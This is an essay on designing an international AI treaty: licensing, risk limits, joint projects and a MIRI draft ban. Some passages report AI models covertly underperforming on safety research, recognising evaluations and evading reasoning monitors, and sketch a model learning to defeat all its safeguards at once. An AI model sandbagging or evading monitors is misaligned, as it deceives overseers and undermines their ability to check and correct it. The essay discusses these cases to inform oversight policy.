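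The first sentence of the treaty's stopping clause is that the safety institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The second is that governments pause development if the institutes determine that it does. Neither covers a model the institutes are unsure about, which is likely to be the usual case. The burden of proof falls on the institutes if development may continue without a determination, and on the developer if it must pause.

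Experts disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who assumes that officials will have to prove danger and wants tests dramatic enough to persuade them, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* puts the burden on the developer and would let independent auditors prohibit a release. Putting the burden on the developer seems better for a top-tier system, because the developer knows far more about its model than any official does and should lose something if it fails to share that knowledge.

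The institutes would also have to recognise each other's results, because each may be able to run its most intrusive tests only on models built in its own country. If the American institute cleared a model and the Chinese authorities disagreed, the treaty would need a rule for whose decision stands. People disagree about whether such an institute should have the power to order a pause. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that Britain's institute remain a technical body with no regulatory role. A treaty could follow that advice by having the institutes report their findings and leaving the decision to pause to another body.

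Penalties need to apply to individuals as well as companies. A fine may look cheap to a company that expects to be the first to build a very valuable system. Anderljung and colleagues note that financial regulators can withdraw a bank's licence and bar individuals from serving as directors of listed companies, and that some financial offences carry prison sentences. An executive who risks a lifetime ban from the industry has a personal reason to listen when the safety team objects.

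### What 0.002 per cent a year would take to prove

The central condition in most licences is the safety case. How strict it is depends on how much risk the authority will accept, and few planners specify a level. When the Existential Risk Observatory first proposed its treaty in a 2024 magazine essay, it suggested that laboratories could keep developing more general AI if they showed a regulator that the model's risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year. It described this as the threshold society accepts for nuclear reactors.

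An annual chance of 0.002 per cent is one in 50,000. The American nuclear regulator's goal, which Scholefield and colleagues cite in the later treaty paper, is a frequency of core damage below one in 10,000. The essay's figure is therefore five times stricter.

This limit may still be too lenient, because core damage is a much smaller disaster than loss of control could be. A reactor core can melt without killing anyone outside the plant. If loss of control killed all eight billion people, an annual risk of one in 50,000 would equal 160,000 expected deaths a year. The limit also applies to each model separately. If regulators licensed 25 models that each just met it, and the risks added up, the total would be 0.05 per cent a year, or about 1 per cent over two decades. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that society accepts the risk from all companies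 together, while most discussion is about one company at a time.

A developer can't show that it meets this standard by running the model and waiting. Under a rule statisticians use, n years without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the yearly failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 2 × 10^-5 would therefore take about 150,000 years without a failure, or 6,000 years with 25 identical systems running at once.

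Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by breaking an accident into steps. They estimate how often a pump fails, how often its backup fails, and multiply. The same method would give an AI developer a much easier task, at least on paper. Suppose a model makes one serious attempt a year to escape control, and three safeguards would each have to fail for it to succeed. The yearly risk is

1 × p × p × p,

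where p is the chance that a safeguard fails when needed. If p is 1 in 37, the result is about 2 × 10^-5, just within the limit. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a safeguard fails less often than that, a tester needs about 110 trials in a row without a failure. A company could run those in an afternoon.

But the multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently, and an AI system, unlike a pump, might study the safeguards around it. Suppose that in one case out of a hundred the same weakness defeats all three, perhaps because the model has worked out how its monitors operate. The risk is then at least 1 per cent a year, 500 times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have to show that a shared weakness is rarer than one in 50,000, which brings back the problem that the method was meant to avoid.

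Caputo and colleagues recommend estimating risk numerically where possible, but they find even the severity of a loss of control hard to estimate. Numerical estimates may be possible for cyberattacks, because small incidents are likely to come before large ones and organisations already report incidents. Where the margin of error is unacceptably wide, Caputo and colleagues would have assessors describe scenarios in detail and place a system in a risk tier according to how much of a scenario has already come true. This is less exact than a number, but it avoids precision that the data can't support. A drafter who wants a numerical limit should specify how developers must calculate the risk, or each applicant will choose the method that gives the lowest estimate.

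### What evaluators could establish in 2026

The easiest safety case to make is that a model is too weak to do the harm in question. Britain's safety institute helped to draft an outline of such a case for cyberattacks, in which the main evidence is that the model fails tests of its abilities. Scholefield and colleagues report that the institute has also said such tests cannot certify that a system is safe. A top-tier model is, by definition, unlikely to be too weak, so its developer has to argue that the safeguards would contain it or that it would not try to do harm. Both arguments depend on how the model behaves when it believes that nobody is checking.

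This has become harder to observe. METR researchers studying the evidence that such a safety case would use found that models can increasingly tell capability tests from alignment tests. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more often showed that it knew it was being evaluated, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. OpenAI also reported that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves differently when tested, 110 clean trials don't show how it behaves outside them.

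OpenAI also reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. Developers now use AI to write tests and build safeguards, so a safety case could rest on a model's poor work without the developer or the regulator knowing.

The finding is limited evidence against licensing. OpenAI discovered the problem itself by comparing matched tasks, which shows that a careful developer can catch it. The company's older GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no such gap. OpenAI also thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, so the failure was partly the concealment. A regulator could reasonably require the same comparison from every applicant.

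Outside evaluators have gained better access to the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

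These arrangements are the closest yet to the inspections a licence would require. But a bank examiner reports to an authority that can restrict the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds. The evaluators also have access because the companies invited them. A licence would give evaluators a legal right to enter, fix the scope of their work in advance, and require them to send the unredacted report to the regulator.

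### When a licence works as a ban

A numerical limit can leave the top tier empty, just as the Future of Life Institute's demand for a proof of alignment with human values would. Under the same text, a regulator that required strong statistical evidence that a system met a limit of 0.002 per cent a year would have to refuse every applicant, while one that accepted developers' own estimates might approve them all.

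The list of banned capabilities in ControlAI's plan includes improving or developing other AI systems. AI already contributes heavily to research at the leading developers, so a regulator that applied this rule strictly could not license any of them unless they greatly changed how they work. When ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, appeared online, a reader objected that the rule was too unpopular to survive. One of the planners replied that it applied only to systems produced by mathematical optimisation, not to software that people write. Another reader pointed out that nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, is produced by mathematical optimisation.

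A small drafting error in a licensing clause can change what is lawful. In its British brief, ControlAI proposes forbidding the development of systems that have no safety case. Its American brief would forbid development "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which, read literally, permits only the systems that nobody can show to be safe.

Some drafters may set an impossible condition on purpose, because they want a ban and find a very strict licence easier to pass. Companies will then keep investing in applications that have no chance, and will press officials to accept weaker evidence. Officials can do that quietly, one case at a time, whereas governments that had openly adopted a ban would have to change it in public. A drafter can test a condition by asking what evidence would satisfy it and whether anyone could produce that evidence within the next few years. If nobody could,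 the honest course is to write a conditional prohibition and say what would end it.

### Keeping the regulator independent

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. AI licensing is unusually vulnerable to it because most of the experts work for the applicants, who are few and have a great deal of money at stake. Anderljung and colleagues warn that an agency with too little expertise will depend on companies for its information, and that regulation can strengthen established firms even when the agency is competent. They suggest making former officials wait before working for companies they regulated, rotating staff, using independent experts, and involving a wide range of interest groups in drafting rules. Subsidies could help smaller developers with the cost of compliance.

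The American version of ControlAI's plan includes a panel of commissioners with staggered terms and nearly equal numbers from the two main parties, so that no president could replace them all at once. ControlAI also suggests that fees from the regulated companies could fund the agency, as they partly fund the US Food and Drug Administration. Fees would pay for more staff, easing the shortage of expertise. But an agency that depends on application fees loses income when it tells an industry to stop. A levy on large data centres, at a rate set by law, would raise the money without rewarding approvals.

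An independent commission is also a poor fit for China, whose regulators work under party-led ministries. The treaty would have to rely more on outside inspection there, as in civil nuclear power, where Chinese agencies work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Recent events in Washington show how regulatory capture can begin. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. One consultant, quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, said that the president had put off signing the stricter version after industry objected. *Democratic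 Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules that same week, while Altman was meeting congressional leaders. None of this proves capture, since companies are entitled to argue their case and may be right to object to 90 days.

Secret rules are harder to judge. In August the White House discussed the review of frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, but kept the resulting rules private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports complaints from developers left out of the discussions. In September a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to release the framework. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that a "narrow few" increasingly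 decide, on national security grounds, who may use these models. A licensing treaty could address much of this criticism by requiring each authority to publish its standards, decisions and reasons, withholding only the dangerous technical details.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with the largest AI companies on 29 September 2026, contains some parts of a licence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

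The Accord covers Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Declaration, but it does not cover Chinese developers. It is also voluntary and lacks the binding features of a licence. Companies do not need permission to begin a training run or release a model, and no public authority can block or suspend the work or punish a breach. The companies hire the auditors who will judge them.

State law does not fill the gap, because neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives anyone the power to block a release. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* describes SB 53 as a pure disclosure law. The RAISE Act goes further and prohibits deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but each developer writes its own safety protocol and decides what counts as reasonable.

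Congress would have to create a licensing power to turn the Accord into a licence, and companies could then challenge that power in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines the likely grounds, which include the First Amendment's protection of speech, the Fourteenth Amendment and the ordinary limits on what agencies may do. American negotiators would need to settle those questions before promising other states a licensing system, because a court could strike down the national law and leave the treaty obligation in place.

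## Reserving the top tier for one international project

Some planners doubt that any company should hold a licence for the top tier, but they don't want the world to give up the most capable AI. They propose an international project that would be the only body allowed to work in that tier. The closest precedent is a 1946 American plan that would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international authority.

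### The nuclear plan of 1946

In January 1946 the UN set up a commission on atomic energy, and a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal began work on what the United States should propose to it. The committee relied on consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which Atomic Archive reproduces, the consultants called it unrealistic to rely on a simple agreement to outlaw nuclear weapons, and concluded that adding international inspectors "holds no promise of adequate security".

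The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all "intrinsically dangerous" work itself. It would mine uranium and thorium, run the plants that could make bomb material, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries and their citizens could do safer work, such as ordinary research and some kinds of power generation, under licence. The Authority would keep reviewing the boundary between dangerous and safer work.

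Part of that boundary rested on the consultants' mistaken expectation that the Authority would supply national power plants with "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that no such fuel is technically possible. A treaty that reserves only AI above a compute threshold for a joint project depends on a similar assumption, that models below the threshold are safe under national control.

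Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), gives the best practical argument for a monopoly. If only the Authority may lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else's plant is "an unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors don't have to work out what its owner intends. The Authority would also do its own weapons research, so that it knew enough to recognise cheating, and spread its plants around the world, so that no country gained a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

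Baruch changed the plan in ways that made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. The original plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. He also left much of the mining and refining to private companies.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan for a complete ban. States would destroy their nuclear weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, national laws would set the penalties, and the veto would stay. According to OSTI's *international control*, he wanted to consider how to enforce the ban only after it was in force.

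### Who had to go first

Each side's plan required the other to give up its main protection first. Baruch's began with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States kept its bombs and most of its know-how. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have lost its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

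The American consultants foresaw this problem. Their chapter on the transition separated the steps that had to come in a fixed order from those that governments could schedule freely. Control of raw materials had to come first. The transfer of American plants and bombs could come earlier or later, and its timing might affect whether other countries accepted the plan, but not whether the plan worked. The consultants also reassured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition, an outcome the Soviet Union had reason to fear.

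The United States and the Soviet Union moved closer on inspections. In November, Stalin approved a proposal from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the two sides never agreed on the veto or the order of steps. The commission approved Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could still block adoption with its Security Council veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the argument over the veto was probably pointless, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would have been the threat of war.

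A fairer order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. The episode is therefore weak evidence that states can never agree to a monopoly. It is more useful as a guide to drafting, because a plan that exposes one side early gives that side a good reason to refuse, whatever its other motives.

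An AI treaty could repeat either mistake. If American developers had to shut down before China declared its chips, the United States would face the same kind of risk as under Gromyko's plan. China would be in the Soviet Union's position under Baruch's plan if inspectors entered its data centres while American companies went on training. A drafter can reduce the problem by requiring both countries to take each step together, first declaring their chips, then stopping their largest training runs, and only then handing models to the joint project.

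Others take the failure as a warning against monopolies in general. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible, and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body that states created in 1957. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, although ControlAI proposes a joint body for AI.

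### MAGIC and GUARD

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the most direct AI counterpart to the nuclear Authority. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train models above a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at 10^24 FLOP. Member states would require cloud providers to block larger runs and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Members would lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

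That number, the same as MIRI's, is out of date, since a ban at that level would now cover models as widely available as DeepSeek-R1. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, lists another of Miotti's plans, with regulation from 10^25 FLOP and a ban only above 10^27. A project founded today would have to either take existing models away from their users or let companies keep systems far stronger than those MAGIC was meant to begin with.

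MAGIC's scientists would start with models at the level of GPT-4, the strongest at the time, and look for designs that do the same things but are easier to understand and keep within limits. If they could prove such a model safe, they would slowly make it more capable. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for such designs and that safer ones may perform worse.

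The security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. MAGIC would cut sensitive systems off from outside networks, divide its scientists into separate groups, and monitor their private lives for signs of trouble. Staff who revealed secrets could go to prison, and those who left could not take similar jobs elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

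Hausenloy and colleagues want broad participation in the ban, which any country could join, but narrow participation in the most advanced research, because each additional nationality in the laboratory makes secrets harder to keep. Members outside the laboratory would still share in its results. The first results would probably be scientific, such as a new treatment for a disease, which costs almost nothing to share once found. General systems that could do much of the economy's work would come later, and members would divide the gains. The promise to divide those gains is much harder to keep, because the amounts are larger and some countries could put the systems to use faster than others.

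ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) gives a similar role to GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. The plan has three phases. Countries first pass national laws against AI that nobody can control, then build international institutions so that rivalry does not undo those laws, and then work out the science needed to build powerful AI safely. GUARD belongs to the second phase. The first phase aims to stop anyone, including GUARD, from building superintelligence for 20 years.

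GUARD's monopoly therefore has a ceiling, while MAGIC could go as far as its safety proofs allowed. Other plans, including Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory, also have ceilings. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, would let a joint laboratory develop very high-risk AI, but would ban AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until there are sufficient safety measures. A ceiling gives up some possible benefits, but it means the treaty does not depend entirely on the project's own judgement of what is safe.

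A reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD fund itself by selling shares and subscriptions, to win the industry's support and shorten the arms race. But shareholders would lose money whenever GUARD paused, which would bring back one of the pressures that the monopoly is supposed to remove. Contributions from member states would take longer to arrange but would be safer.

### A joint project without a monopoly

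Countries can also build AI together without forbidding it to anyone else. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose this for "bridge powers", countries with real strength in AI but too little to reach the frontier alone. They estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Other countries risk having to choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind.

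Members would pool chips, data and researchers, and share costs and licences in proportion to what each put in. Most of the work would take place at a few core sites. Abecassis and colleagues count talent among the bridge powers' advantages, since 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Money is a bigger obstacle. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028 and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, but warn that such estimates are unreliable.

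The blueprint and MAGIC are both multinational but nearly opposite. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to compete with the leading developers, and list stronger economies and armed forces among the benefits. They hope that developing AI responsibly will attract researchers and push competitors to do the same. MAGIC would shut down those competitors, and would have to shut down the partnership too. According to the memo, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025. Working together at 40 per cent efficiency, those chips would pass MAGIC's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours, and Aguirre's threshold of 10^27 in about a year.

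The blueprint could still make a later treaty easier to reach, because its members would have something to bargain with. But until that treaty exists, the partnership adds another developer at the frontier. A government that joins for safety should ask whether the partnership would accept a limit its competitors have not accepted.

### Whether the builder matters

The main objection to exempting an international project is that if nobody knows how to build a top-tier system safely, an international body won't know either. Scholefield and colleagues would apply their treaty to international institutes as well as companies, and Scher and colleagues would halt dangerous development for everyone until it can go ahead without the risks.

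The comparison with nuclear weapons fails here. The nuclear Authority was meant to protect the world from governments that might seize or misuse the technology, and engineers already knew how to run the plants. Zaidi and Dafoe note that accidents with AI are likely to be harder to manage because AI systems, unlike reactors and bombs, are intelligent and adapt.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of builders matters. Suppose n developers each build a top-tier system, and each has an independent chance q of losing control of it. The chance that at least one of them does is

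1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each of five developers has an independent 5 per cent chance, q, of causing disaster, the total risk is about 23 per cent, and a single project would cut it to 5 per cent. If q is 90 per cent, five developers make disaster almost certain, but a single project still leaves a 90 per cent chance. A monopoly by itself therefore helps most when builders already know most of what they need to avoid disaster. To answer the objection, supporters of a single project have to show that it would also lower q.

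Miotti and Wasil first argue, in *Taking control* (2023), that the international project, MAGIC, could study powerful systems without racing, because they expect a global compute cap to keep competitors from following close behind. But the race would end because of the cap, so a ban with no exempt project would end it just as well. An exempt project would also let researchers experiment on systems more capable than any that others may build, which is worth the risk only if safety research needs such systems.

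Safety research may require more capable models, because some problems appear only in them. Researchers could not study how models recognise alignment tests, for example, until some models could do so. But there is still a great deal to learn about existing models, and MAGIC's first task, reproducing existing abilities in a safer design, does not require a more capable one. A cautious treaty could fund that work first and leave the exemption for later.

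The second argument is that a single project would be more secure. This is convincing for theft and sabotage, and cutting systems off from outside networks would also make a breach like the one at Hugging Face much harder. But the project exists to produce things that people will use, so its results have to be released. Hausenloy and colleagues propose checking each result first, but the checkers may eventually have to judge work that the system understands better than they do.

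The last argument, and I think the best, is that a project with no lawful competitors could stop work more easily than a company that may lose customers by pausing. Stopping would still be hard for scientists who had spent years on a system and for governments that had joined in the hope of cures and growth. Cass-Beggs and others suggest separate bodies for political decisions, scientific advice, monitoring, research and disputes. A drafter who follows them should give the monitoring agency the power to halt the laboratory's work, so that the builders do not decide whether their own system is safe.

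How well this answers the objection depends on the standard of proof. If MAGIC had to prove each system safe before building a stronger one, it might build nothing new for years, and the treaty would work as a conditional ban under which MAGIC could still do research. If members could relax that standard under pressure, they would be permitting the project to take the same risk a company would.

### Power, theft and departures

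Even a system that worked perfectly would give great power to whoever directed it. Miotti and Wasil expect MAGIC to bring democratic oversight, but control would depend on the voting rules. In the nuclear talks, Soviet delegates complained that the United States would run the Authority through a majority it could always count on. Requiring unanimity would avoid that, but if every decision required it, a single member could keep a dangerous project running. The treaty could make training runs easier to stop than to start, for instance by letting a few members suspend a run but requiring a large majority to begin one. It also needs to specify who may use the finished systems, including whether armed forces may.

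The project's location is another problem. The nuclear planners spread their plants among countries so that a seizure would not leave one country far ahead. This works badly for AI because a plant holds only part of the world's bomb material, while anyone who seizes a full copy of a model has the whole model. A single site would let the host country seize everything, but several sites would give thieves more places to try. Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a single site but would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, partly because independent groups may make faster progress on safety.

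A single site leaves fewer places to guard than an industry with several leading companies, but one successful theft there would take the most capable AI in the world. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, as proof that a large project can keep its secrets, since about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The programme hid its purpose from the public, but not from the Soviet Union, which had a spy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, inside Los Alamos. An international project would be easier for spies to enter, because member states would expect to send their own people.

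A member that withdraws from the treaty can also take with it what its scientists have learned. Non-compete clauses and threats of prison restrain those scientists only while some government is willing to enforce them, and a country that has just withdrawn will not punish its own citizens for helping it. The American consultants of 1946 thought that plants and stockpiles could change hands on a schedule, but that knowledge could not be taken back once another country had it. They proposed releasing the knowledge in stages, as the Authority's work required.

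AI makes this harder, because research meant to make systems safer could also make them more powerful. For example, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC might find a way to get the same abilities from a smaller, more manageable model. Anyone who applied that method to the largest models would get something much stronger. They therefore propose that MAGIC review research carefully before sharing it, even with member states. This review limits what a departing member can use to shorten its breakout time, but it also gives the other members less reason to stay.

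## Writing a ban that ends when safety is shown

A drafter who wants neither a licence nor an exempt project must write a ban that applies to everyone. The most complete text available is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. They believe that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to make superintelligence safe, and they would halt its development until somebody does, potentially for decades. Their draft has fifteen articles, and they describe its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

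### The core promise

Under Article I, each state promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. It also promises to stop activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, because a developer could build it by accident. The international protocol on blinding lasers, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, has no such clause. It forbids states to use or transfer the weapons, but does not prohibit testing them or making them unintentionally.

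Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far above human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No court could safely test for that, which is the usual weakness of a ban defined by outcome. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by having the treaty presume that a developer that exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever its actual intent.

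The draft is weakest on how the ban ends. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration and no article sets conditions for ending it, so the articles alone would create a permanent ban. The preamble does refer to "present conditions", and in their commentary Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the ban, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems. A drafter who wants a conditional ban would need to put such conditions in the treaty itself. Otherwise the limits rise only if the United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, both agree to raise them.

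### What developers may train

| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

Before a training run in the middle band, the developer's government sends the code, the data and an estimate of the compute to the treaty's technical agency. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. The code may use only techniques on the agency's approved list. During the run, the agency can examine copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying.

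These rules would cover a good deal of academic work. Sixteen H100 chips, which MIRI's *Summary* compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. A French university with such a cluster would therefore need permission from both the United States and China for any training run that used the whole cluster for longer than that. Reaching 10^24 FLOP on the same chips would take about two years, which is why the draft leaves clusters of that size outside the monitored facilities.

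The separate limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Some had published their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and nobody can take those copies back. The draft lets people keep using existing models but limits how much further anyone may train them. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP may be given at most a thousandth of that amount in additional training.

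The draft does not specify whether successive training runs on the same model count together toward the limit. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each stay under the limit but would total nine times that amount. Inspectors might notice, since each of those runs would need approval, but runs below 10^22 FLOP need none. A drafter can close the gap by counting all the training a model has received since the treaty took effect.

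People could still use existing AI services and develop narrow systems for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. The technical agency may authorise training above 10^24 FLOP for work that its director-general considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes it.

The permission to keep running existing models is out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, such models did not obviously seem able to do much to help create superintelligence. They also warned that once AI could automate much of AI development, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, and that this would require more invasive monitoring. Leading developers now rely heavily on AI for research, so a treaty drafted today would need a rule against using existing models for forbidden work, and perhaps limits on access to the strongest ones.

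### Why a compute limit needs a research limit

A compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues also assume that compute needs fall threefold each year, and they worry that inspectors will have to watch smaller and smaller clusters.

According to MIRI, one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so a cluster of 16 is worth between 48 and 160 of them. If the threefold rate continued, a single home computer could match what such a cluster does today after

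ln 48 / ln 3 ≈ 3.5 years, or ln 160 / ln 3 ≈ 4.6 years.

Inspectors would then have to watch people's homes to keep the same level of control. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable in any case.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite a study which found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. If progress were steady, governments would at least have warning that their limits were failing, but with a jump they might not. Scher and colleagues also worry about entirely different approaches to AI, which might need far less compute than current methods.

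Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI
- ways to spread training over many small sites or evade the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical agency would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work, which states may not fund, host, teach or publish. The article's four categories of restricted research leave out better ways of running a finished model, although Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the ban should cover such methods. The article's general wording might be enough to include them, but a researcher facing prosecution should be able to find the offence in the list.

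Even a partly effective research ban could help a great deal. If it slowed the yearly fall in compute needs from threefold to 1.2-fold, a hundredfold fall would take about 25 years instead of 4.2. A limit set well below the danger level would then last for decades without adjustment.

### What the research ban costs science

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope to do very little damage outside AI, but accept that the ban may have to be broad within it. The clauses on chips make that hope doubtful. Factories use some of the same processes for AI chips and smartphone chips, so a ban on improving manufacturing would probably slow progress in phones too. The draft also restricts research into efficient chips, partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide, so every lawful data centre would have to give up those energy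 savings.

Safety research would also suffer, although Article VIII does not target it. Work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable. Training with human feedback, for example, grew partly out of safety research and made chatbots far more useful. Under the draft, the technical agency would have to decide whether the gain in reliability mattered more than the gain in capability, and a cautious official would have good reason to refuse.

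To enforce the ban, each country would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A looser definition would include many more people, as about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences and the main hardware companies employ around a million. The plan also depends on people doing the research. A small team with many AI agents could now do work that once needed a large laboratory, and interviews with well-known scientists would not reveal it.

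Not all precedents for controls of this kind are encouraging. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen produced it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the secrecy rule violates freedom of speech. The United States also treated cryptography as a munition until 1996. The techniques it restricted now protect online banking, which suggests that a research ban can hold back useful work for years before a government lifts it.

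Scientists are more likely to cooperate if they help write the rules and can still earn a living. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed to guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. After the Cold War, an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills. An AI treaty could likewise pay researchers to move into narrow AI, or into the safety work that might end the ban.

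### Shorter texts and fixed terms

Most other proposals for a ban are much less detailed. The best known is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. A draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (2026), for a moratorium on new AI data centres, quotes the statement and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its supporters. The signatories do not specify a compute limit or who would judge whether a consensus exists. Leaving these open probably helped them to agree, but a treaty would have to settle both.

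In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision is a global ban on developing AI above a compute threshold that the parties would agree on. It also provides for emergency plans, whistleblower protection and negotiations on an agency to enforce the ban. Their draft is easier to negotiate than MIRI's because it starts with one number, but a compute cap alone does not stop progress in algorithms.

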